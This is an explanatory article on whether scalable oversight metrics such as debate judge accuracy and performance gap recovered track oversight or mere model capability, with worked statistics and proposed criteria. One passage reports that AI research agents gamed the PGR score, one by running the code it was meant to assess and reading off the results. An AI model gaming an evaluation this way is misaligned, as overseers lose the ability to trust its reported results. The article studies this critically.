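# Do scalable oversight metrics measure oversight or general model capability?

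## What do scalable oversight experiments measure, and why suspect the measure?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers have steered language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) predicts that when raters cannot, RLHF will produce models that sound truthful whether or not they are.

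In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by whether a person can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In a third group, any flaws in the answer are too subtle for a person to find without help, so a person's rating may be worth little. For example, if an AI assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, the user could not tell whether the program was safe to run.

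Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add that the supervisor should do this by using the AI's own growing abilities. This makes sense because unaided people are assumed to be unable to supervise such models adequately. But if oversight depends on the AI's capability, it will be hard to measure the two separately.

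The overseer is a person or small model that is weaker than the overseen model. A protocol is the fixed procedure by which the overseer gets its evidence.

### Stand-ins for the human and the machine

If an overseer cannot tell whether a model's answer is right, an experimenter who knows no more than the overseer cannot tell whether the oversight worked. Researchers therefore simulate this situation on a smaller scale, with an overseer who is weaker than the model and an experimenter who knows the correct answers.

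Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model knows more about some task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

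Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and from QuALITY, which has reading questions about long stories that participants had five minutes to answer. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% correct alone and 75% with the model, while the best automatic use of the model reached 66%. On QuALITY, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the best automatic use reached 67%.

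The answer key made such experiments easy to run and repeat, and later work kept it. But it also changed what they measure. Cotra's design tests whether non-experts managed to align a model, in the judgement of people who know the subject, while the simplified design counts correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Bowman and colleagues distinguish alignment from capability. A model is capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on good data, gets it to perform well, and it is misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks. This distinction is useful, but it defines both terms by scores on the same task.

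### A judge who hears the arguments

In one family of experiments, a judge decides a question after hearing from stronger models. Debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced, is the best-known protocol. Two AI agents give answers and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks the winner, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a single move by a superhuman program, but if another copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

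Most experiments since then use questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assign a debater to each answer. The judge often lacks information that the debaters have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a story that the judge never sees. The debaters argue for three rounds and may quote the story, and a software tool marks which quotations are genuine.

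Michael and colleagues supplied the usual comparison, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The expert's assigned answer is correct only half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one rater faces one unreliable expert whom nobody contradicts. Kenton and colleagues also include a simpler baseline, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model.

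The usual score is judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. For debate, Khan and colleagues compute it from matches between two copies of the same model. For consultancy, they average two accuracies, one with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and one with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer. They also note that the score requires known answers, even though oversight is meant to work without them.

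The judge in these experiments may be a person or a smaller language model. Kenton and colleagues chose models because they cost less and allow faster experiments. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in most settings, debate did not give weaker model judges gains comparable to those of human judges. Low accuracy with a model judge may therefore be due to the model being a poor substitute for a human, and not only to the protocol.

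### A student who learns from weak labels

The other family dispenses with the argument and looks at training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model play the part of the human supervisor and a large one the part of the future system. They proceed in three steps:

1. They train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
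2. They train the large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model could do on the task.

The student might simply copy its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues hope for something better. A large pretrained model may already represent what the task requires, in which case the weak labels need only point it to the right task. How far this succeeds is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

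PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

All three scores come from the same test. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 percentage points, and the student covers 15 of them, so PGR is 15 / 20 = 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

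Burns and colleagues list ways in which this set-up differs from the real problem, and one of them affects what PGR measures. Today's large models learned from text that people wrote, so they have already seen human-level performance on many of the test tasks. Drawing out what they learned from that text may be much easier than drawing out knowledge that no human ever wrote down.

### More right answers, or better oversight?

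Judge accuracy and PGR are both calculated from the number of correct answers, and more capable models give more correct answers with or without good supervision. A higher score alone therefore does not show whether the protocol improved or the experimenters used better models.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be right just as often without providing any oversight. A better model would raise that accuracy further. In consultancy, where the experimenter assigns the answer the model argues for, the same judge's accuracy drops to 50%, although the judge is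 just as useless as before.

A milder version of the problem arises when judges mark a single proposed answer as right or wrong, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One of the models proposing answers solved about 74% of the coding problems by itself, so a judge that approved all of its answers would be right about 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect proposals and weights the two equally.

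PGR is open to the same doubt. In the worked example, the student scored 0.75. PGR would be the same whether the weak labels drew out knowledge that the large model would not otherwise have used, or the large model would have scored 0.75 with no labels at all and the supervisor contributed nothing.

According to Kenton and colleagues, one aim of the field is for judges to become more accurate as AI becomes more capable, so it is not a fault for oversight to improve as models improve. The suspicion is only that the score does not show that the protocol caused the improvement.

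This matters most when people choose methods by the score. A laboratory that funds whatever raises PGR could end up funding capability research while believing it was funding oversight. Automation has also made this selection much faster. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, tested them and received a PGR for each attempt. Anthropic chose the problem partly because it offered a single objective score to pursue. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that, on maths and coding tests, the agents found ways to score well that used neither the weak supervision nor the strong model's latent abilities. One agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the results. This was cheating, not a gain in capability, but it illustrates how readily an automated researcher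 will exploit any gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

In August 2026 Anthropic described another experiment, in which Claude tried to improve models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The experimenters rejected any method that damaged general capabilities. This rule is sensible, but it would not by itself exclude a method that improved benchmark scores by making the model more capable.

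### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The complaint that scalable oversight "just measures capability" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that scalable oversight metrics measure general capability may be about the question set, meaning that models that are more capable in general also answer more of these questions correctly when they work alone. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found this for QuALITY and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both are common in oversight experiments. The finding is to be expected, because experimenters need questions that a strong model answers better than a weak overseer does, so that there is a gap for oversight to bridge. The measurement involves no overseer, so it provides little evidence about oversight.

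It may instead be the claim that the metric itself, judge accuracy or PGR, rises as the models in the experiment become more capable. This does not follow from the claim about the questions. Suppose better models raise all three scores in the worked example by ten points, to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. Every model now answers more questions correctly, but PGR is still 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. Real models' scores may not all rise by the same amount, so testing the claim requires data on many pairs of models.

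The most damaging version is that the method itself, whether a protocol or a training technique, adds only general capability. Ren and colleagues come close to this when they infer from their result on the question sets that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of raising capability. That inference is too quick, because a debate experiment on QuALITY can compare debate with consultancy using the same debaters and the same judge, even if the question set tracks capability closely. If the judge then does better under debate, the improvement cannot come from a better model.

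Such a comparison still leaves other explanations open. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who answers alone often has less information than one who has heard a debate, so part of the gain over the unaided judge may come from the extra information. A method can also require capable models to work. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for the three most capable of their five pairs of models. The benefit appeared only where the model criticising an answer was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of merely summarising it. They acknowledge that both conditions are matters of capability. A method that depends on capable models may still add something that those models would not provide without it.

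## How is a capability correlation computed, and what did it show for scalable oversight?

The evidence that oversight questions measure general capability is a rank correlation across models. Ren and colleagues devised this test for all kinds of safety benchmarks because they were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains as safety gains. If a benchmark score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to pursue differential progress, which means improving a safety property beyond what general capability gains bring.

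### From twelve benchmarks to one score

The test starts from a table of scores, with a row for each language model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH (competition problems), HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They built one table for 26 chat models and another for 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The twelve benchmarks did not include GPQA or QuALITY, so the later comparison with them is not circular.

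Some benchmarks are harder than others, and some spread the models out more. The next step therefore rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that each entry gives a model's distance from the average in standard deviations. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. That sum is the model's capability score:

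capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so if all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models scored from −7.56 (Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat) to 4.85 (Mixtral 8x22B Instruct). These scores are relative to the set of models, so a different set would change them.

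This one direction, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) presented the work on the forum LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the commenter shash42 asked why they had not used a plain average of the benchmarks, which would also give one number per model. adamk replied that PCA gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish models, and that an average would probably have led to very similar results.

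The last step compares two rankings of the same models, one by capability score and one by score on a safety benchmark, with the safety benchmark oriented so that higher means safer. Spearman's rank correlation measures their agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the metric. Four models are out by one place and one is not out at all, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so the answer is 0.8 whether the metric runs from 20% to 90% across the five models or from 50% to 51%.

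Ren and colleagues also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where they had no published figure, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This correlation is a useful check because it does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks. However, capability score and compute correlate at 0.965 across the base models, so the two measures are nearly the same in practice.

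### The result for GPQA and QuALITY

For chat models, the capability correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so these are 0.777 and 0.888 on the usual scale. The table compares them with four other benchmarks from the same study: TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; the ambiguous questions of BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to elicit harmful content; and avoidance of sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's preferred answer.

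| Benchmark | Capability correlation, chat models | Capability correlation, base models | Compute correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| GPQA | 77.7% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | 30.8% | −17.5% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −79.2% | −15.2% |
| Avoidance of sycophancy | −66.8% | −65.6% | −66.8% |

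For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and they count a correlation under 40% as low. By these standards, GPQA and QuALITY are capability benchmarks.

The 67.5% figure makes the case look a little stronger than it is. It is an average over pairs of single benchmarks, whereas the figures for GPQA and QuALITY are correlations with a composite of twelve benchmarks, which averages out much of the noise in each one. Each of the twelve benchmarks' own correlation with the capability score is a closer comparison, although each has a small advantage because it is part of that score. For chat models, these correlations average 83% and range from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. QuALITY's correlation is higher than those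 of ten of the twelve. GPQA's is higher only than MATH's, but still well within the range of the capability benchmarks.

Later researchers have treated GPQA as a capability benchmark without arguing for it. It has the largest weight on the first principal component in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. So the finding about the question sets is probably right, and it holds for newer models too.

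This finding is still only about question sets, because each model answered the questions alone. The 88.8% would be the same whether every debate experiment on QuALITY had completely failed or succeeded.

Ren and colleagues anticipate the reply that researchers can hold the model constant when they compare methods. They accept that a metric which tracks capability across models may still isolate the right property within one model, and they give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence fits its accuracy. But they object that the norm of holding the model constant does not last. They write that early research on whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, and that follow-up work drifted to metrics that did not. If a metric correlated with capability becomes popular, people will be under pressure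 to raise it by whatever means are easiest. This is a reasonable worry about how a field behaves over time, but it does not count against an experiment that did hold the models constant.

### Which models, and how many?

On the forum, shash42 objected that a correlation across existing models reflects how AI happened to develop and may not describe the benchmark itself. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers had more safety research to draw on, so capability and safety scores could rise together without either causing the other. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by picking models with safety training. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal or intrinsic link and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used. But adamk defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems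 will persist as models grow, and said the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family.

shash42's objection holds for some benchmarks in the table. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions is positive among base models and negative among chat models, and the one for jailbreak resistance changes from −79% to −31%. The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY barely change, so the objection only slightly weakens the oversight result, though the chat and base models come from the same few families and years.

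A capability correlation also depends on the range of models tested. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, and Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark. Differences in size have the same effect. Ren and colleagues' chat models run from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and the smallest will do worse than the largest on nearly any question with a right answer. A high correlation over such a range is weak evidence about how two models of similar strength compare, which is what a developer usually has to judge.

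Small samples are an even bigger problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model the record of an agent's actions and asks whether they were unsafe, which is close to an overseer's job. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score on the first nine models, but 0.16 on twenty. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also vanished, with the correlation going from −0.64 on seven models to 0.02 on eighteen. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

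With 26 models, the standard approximation for the error of a correlation (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.90 for GPQA's 0.777 and about 0.76 to 0.95 for QuALITY's 0.888. Both intervals are entirely above the 0.40 threshold. Benchmarks near the threshold are harder to classify. One that scores exactly 0.40 has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.68, so its true correlation could be close to zero or as high as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks.

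Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 26 models as independent. Eight are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and the other eighteen come from seven developers. Models in a family share training data and methods, so the eighth Qwen model adds less information than a model from a new developer would. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues more generally that models are not independent draws from a population, since each developer builds on earlier work and aims at known benchmarks.

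One remedy is to resample whole families when computing intervals, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did for 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Their results support the general idea of the capability test. For example, accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it did other bias benchmarks. They also found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more than those meant to measure the same thing. Most oversight experiments use multiple choice, as do GPQA, QuALITY and most of Ren and colleagues' twelve capability benchmarks, so format may account for part of the agreement.

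Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about slope, a term that Ren and colleagues use but do not explain in their methods section. A correlation shows how consistently a score rises with capability, and the slope shows by how much. nostalgebraist suggested that the slope might be all that matters, since a metric is useful for safetywashing only if it rises a lot with capability. adamk replied that they had used correlations as a standard measure across benchmarks, and agreed that the spread of scores matters. If all models score nearly the same, a method aimed at safety will stand out, even if the tiny differences between models follow capability perfectly. Likewise, if stronger debaters raise judge accuracy from 70% to 71%, the rank correlation with capability may be perfect, but that correlation would be no reason to doubt a protocol that adds ten points.

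adamk and colleagues also limit what the test is for. They distinguish diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of capability, from hill-climbing benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise. Their analysis concerns hill-climbing benchmarks. In an oversight experiment, however, researchers are not trying to raise the model's unaided score on GPQA or QuALITY. They are trying to raise judge accuracy or PGR, so by this distinction those are the numbers to test.

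### Is there one general capability?

The test also assumes that one number can stand for general capability. Work since 2024 mostly supports this as an approximation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, where a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79.

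One public index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index maintained by Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that link them. This would be useful for oversight research, where experiments from different years use different models.

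Other results suggest that a single capability score leaves out some differences between models. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component explained only about half the variance. A weaker second component separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and maths, nearly all of which were versions of Claude. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 benchmarks, describes several latent skills on which models differ substantially. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from late 2024 on, but those figures come from only eight and four models respectively, so they are weak evidence. The best evidence is probably from Zhu, who found that several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark only slightly better than a single average did. The average alone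 already accounted for 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks Zhu was most interested in.

It is also unclear what the dominant factor represents. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected it was largely a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that size predicts. In Zhu's newer data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. This lends some support to shash42's objection, because anything else that changed over the same period will also correlate with capability.

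Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds produce much the same benchmark data, but in a contingent world, controlling for general capability can miss gains in specific abilities. For example, a developer could train a model specifically to argue well or to read long documents. This would raise its judge accuracy under debate but barely change its general capability score, so the gain would look like better oversight. An oversight study should therefore also control for how well each model does alone on the task in question.

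### A score that belongs to a pair

A benchmark score belongs to one model, so there is one capability score to set beside it. Judge accuracy and PGR belong to an overseer, an overseen model, a protocol and a task. Correlating judge accuracy with the debaters' capability alone would mix in whatever the judge contributed, and correlating it with the judge's alone would have the opposite fault. The natural extension is a regression with a term for each ingredient:

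score = a + b × (overseer's capability) + c × (overseen model's capability) + protocol effect + task effect + error

The coefficients b and c measure how much the score changes as the models become more capable. The quantity of interest is the protocol effect, which is the difference in score that remains between, say, debate and consultancy when both capabilities are held fixed.

Suppose, for illustration, that judge accuracy in percent is 50 + 3 × the overseer's capability score + 2 × the overseen model's capability score, plus 4 points under debate. An overseer with a score of 1 and an overseen model with a score of 4 reach 61% under consultancy and 65% under debate. If a newer model with a score of 6 replaces the overseen model, consultancy reaches 65% and debate reaches 69%. Comparing last year's consultancy with this year's debate would show a gain of 8 points, half of which came from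 the newer model.

The gap between the two capabilities is what makes oversight hard, but adding it as a third variable gives the regression no new information, because the gap is just the overseen model's capability minus the overseer's. In the illustration, coefficients of 3 for the overseer, 2 for the overseen model and 0 for the gap give the same predictions as coefficients of 4, 1 and 1. For the pair above, both sets add 11 points to the 50. No amount of data could distinguish the two sets, and statistical software will either drop a variable or return an error.

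The gap can replace one of the capabilities, however. In the illustration, 5 × overseer + 2 × gap is the same equation rewritten. A curved function of the gap, such as its square, can also be added. Using the gap alone is riskier because it assumes that a weak pair and a strong pair with the same gap will do equally well, which needs to be tested.

If experimenters always pair new overseers with new overseen models, the two capabilities rise together and the regression cannot separate their effects. It is better to run every overseer with every overseen model under every protocol. Five overseers and six overseen models then make 30 pairs, but these come from only eleven models, and one unusual overseer affects six pairs. The intervals should therefore come from resampling models or model families rather than pairs. The capability score must also exclude the question set used in the experiment,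 so an experiment on GPQA needs an index that leaves out GPQA.

Human overseers can't be placed on a capability scale for language models. The experimenter can instead use their accuracy without help, or assign them to protocols at random.

### How noise can look like independence

A low capability correlation may mean that a metric measures something other than capability. It may also mean that the metric measures very little of anything. The reliability of a metric is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences and would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. Noise shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

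observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the capability score)

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations. A metric with a reliability of 0.3 cannot correlate above √0.3, or about 0.55, with anything, even a noise-free capability score. If its true correlation with capability is 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.38, which is low by Ren and colleagues' standard.

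Reliability can easily be that low. If a judge answers 100 questions and gets about 75% right, the score has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points from chance alone. If the true accuracies of the pairs in the study have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true variance is 9 and the noise variance is about 19, so reliability is roughly 0.32. With 1,000 questions per pair, it would be about 0.83.

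This matters especially for metrics that try to remove capability by subtraction, such as the gain from debate over consultancy. If each protocol is tested on its own 100 questions, the noise variances add up to about 37 squared points. If the true gains vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured gain has a reliability of about 0.1, and its correlation with any other measure can't exceed about 0.31. It would then pass the 40% test even if the true gain correlated perfectly with capability. Testing both protocols on the same questions helps because some of the noise cancels, and using more questions also helps.

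Noise in the capability score causes a different problem. Kearns points out that PCA has no term for measurement error, so quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the capability estimates. A regression that controls for a noisy capability score removes only part of capability's influence, and the rest can be mistaken for an effect of the protocol. This cannot happen if every pair is tested under every protocol, because the protocols are then compared on the same models. Adding models does not solve the problem by itself, but it is necessary for precision. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 19 models they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or more.

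### Four criteria for survival

The following criteria are this reference's own, not an established standard. An oversight result survives the charge that it only measures capability if it meets all four:

1. The method's effect remains with the capabilities of both the overseer and the overseen model fixed. The simplest way to show this is to run the rival methods with the same models on the same questions. Where the models differ, the regression has to do the work.
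2. The method beats the best capability-only baseline, meaning the best score that the same models reach without it. Candidates are the overseer alone, the overseen model alone, and simple rules such as accepting every answer. Bowman and colleagues' result on MMLU meets this criterion, because people with a model did better than both people alone and the best automatic use of the model.
3. The effect persists as the models grow. A protocol that adds ten points with weak models and nothing with strong ones has failed at the purpose of scalable oversight, whatever its average. In the regression, this calls for a term that lets the protocol effect change with each model's capability.
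4. The measurement is precise enough that a low correlation with capability is not just noise. A study that reports a low correlation should give its interval, with model families taken into account, and the reliability of the metric, so that readers can see whether a high correlation could have shown up at all.

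## Does PGR cancel out general capability?

PGR cancels some effects of general capability but not others. It stays the same if all three scores rise by the same amount, as in the earlier worked example, or are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 0.60 and a training method always brings the student halfway from the supervisor's score to the ceiling. Three students of increasing size, with ceilings of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, would score 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. Student accuracy rises with capability, but PGR stays at 0.5.

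Something close to this can happen with real models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-2 scored 64.7% and its student 77.9%, while Qwen scored 83.8% and its student 88.1%. The student's accuracy was about ten points higher with Qwen, but PGR was nearly the same, at 46% with GPT-2 and 45% with Qwen. On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, PGR was 21% with both. PGR did differ on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where it was 4% with GPT-2 and 18% with Qwen.

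PGR therefore has an advantage over raw accuracy. Its weakness is that it measures the student's gain from the supervisor's score, when the student actually started from whatever it had learned in pretraining.

### A student that ignores its labels

Suppose the supervisor scores 0.60, the ceiling is 0.80, and the strong model's zero-shot baseline is 0.78, which is its score without supervision from the weak model. If training on the weak labels leaves its answers unchanged, the student also scores 0.78. Its PGR is then 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90, although no oversight took place.

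Write w for the weak supervisor's score, z for the zero-shot baseline, s for the student's score and c for the ceiling. A student that ignores its labels has s = z, so its PGR, here called PGR₀, is

PGR₀ = (z − w) / (c − w) = 1 − (c − z) / (c − w)

The last fraction is the part of the gap that the strong model cannot cover by itself. If better pretraining makes prompting nearly as good as fine-tuning on true labels, while the supervisor stays the same, this fraction shrinks and PGR₀ moves towards 1. General capability therefore still affects PGR₀ through z, which does not appear in the formula for PGR.

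On yes-or-no questions, whenever the student and the supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student's lead, s − w, is therefore the share of questions on which it disagrees and is right, minus the share on which it disagrees and is wrong. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for models that predict numbers. Under its assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the "misfit", the student's error when scored against the supervisor's labels. So a high PGR requires a student that disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The student may have learned the task from those labels and then corrected them, or it may never have used them.

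Some methods raise PGR by using less of the supervision. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer on its own, and replaced the weak labels on those questions with the strong model's answers. They also smoothed the remaining weak labels. PGR on SciQ rose from 46% to 65% with GPT-2 as supervisor, and from 45% to 71% with the Qwen model. Without the classifier, PGR with the Qwen model was 63%, so the replacement explains only part of that gain.

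*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without a supervisor. The algorithm starts from a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. The set should also obey simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right. The model then trains on these labels. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to grade-school maths problems, this worked as well as training on true labels. When guessing an author's gender from a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy, the same as with true labels, while human annotators reached 60%. If those annotators counted as the weak supervisor, PGR would be 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, although the algorithm never used their labels.

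The ignored-labels case is therefore realistic, but only for concepts the pretrained model already has. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the question indicates this preference, and their method did no better than chance. A supervisor could help here, because the model can learn the preference only from labels.

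Burns and colleagues want the weak labels to draw out the student's prior knowledge, so they would not regard using it as cheating. Some evidence suggests that their students did use the labels. With plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, so the two must have shared some mistakes. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign of imitation, but two models can also make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for both. In the invented example, a student that ignored its labels would agree with the supervisor on about 56% of questions if their errors were independent. Agreement could be as high as 82% if the student correctly answered every question that the supervisor did. A better test would compare how often the student and the zero-shot model each agree with the supervisor.

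Training on a weak supervisor's labels can also make a student less accurate. When Burns and colleagues trained models to find the best move in chess puzzles, some students of much weaker supervisors scored below the zero-shot baseline for a model of their size. PGR cannot show this, because a student that lost accuracy in training can still outperform its supervisor and so have a positive PGR.

### Starting from the better baseline

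A simple repair is to measure from the supervisor's score or the zero-shot baseline, whichever is higher:

adjusted recovery = (s − b) / (c − b), where b = max(w, z)

In the example, b is 0.78, so a student that ignores its labels gets 0 instead of 0.90. A student that scores 0.79 has a PGR of 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95, but an adjusted recovery of only 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. If the supervisor is better than the zero-shot model, adjusted recovery equals PGR. Otherwise, the two are related by

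adjusted recovery = (PGR − PGR₀) / (1 − PGR₀)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, has the same form.

This formula is an illustration, not an established metric, but its main idea has published precedents. Researchers studying human-AI complementarity test whether people and AI together do better than either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found that they did when checking facts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested this on a wider range of tasks. People scored 49.9%, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, and a combination that chose between their answers based on confidence scored 69.3%. The combination scored 19.4 points above people but only 0.4 above GPT-5-mini.

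*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) supplements PGR with an "outperforming ratio" (OPR). They train a strong model directly on the small set of true labels that the weak supervisor learned from, then divide that model's error by the student's error. A ratio below 1 means it would have been better to skip the weak supervisor. This baseline differs from z because it uses some true labels, but it serves a similar purpose.

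Their formulas for linear models show how far OPR and PGR can diverge. Suppose the supervisor uses 200 feature dimensions and the student 100, with an overlap of 90. The supervisor learns from 400 true labels, the student has unlimited weakly labelled examples, and all error comes from noise in the true labels. PGR is then 0.55 and OPR is 0.74. The student recovers more than half the gap but still does worse than a strong model trained directly on the 400 labels.

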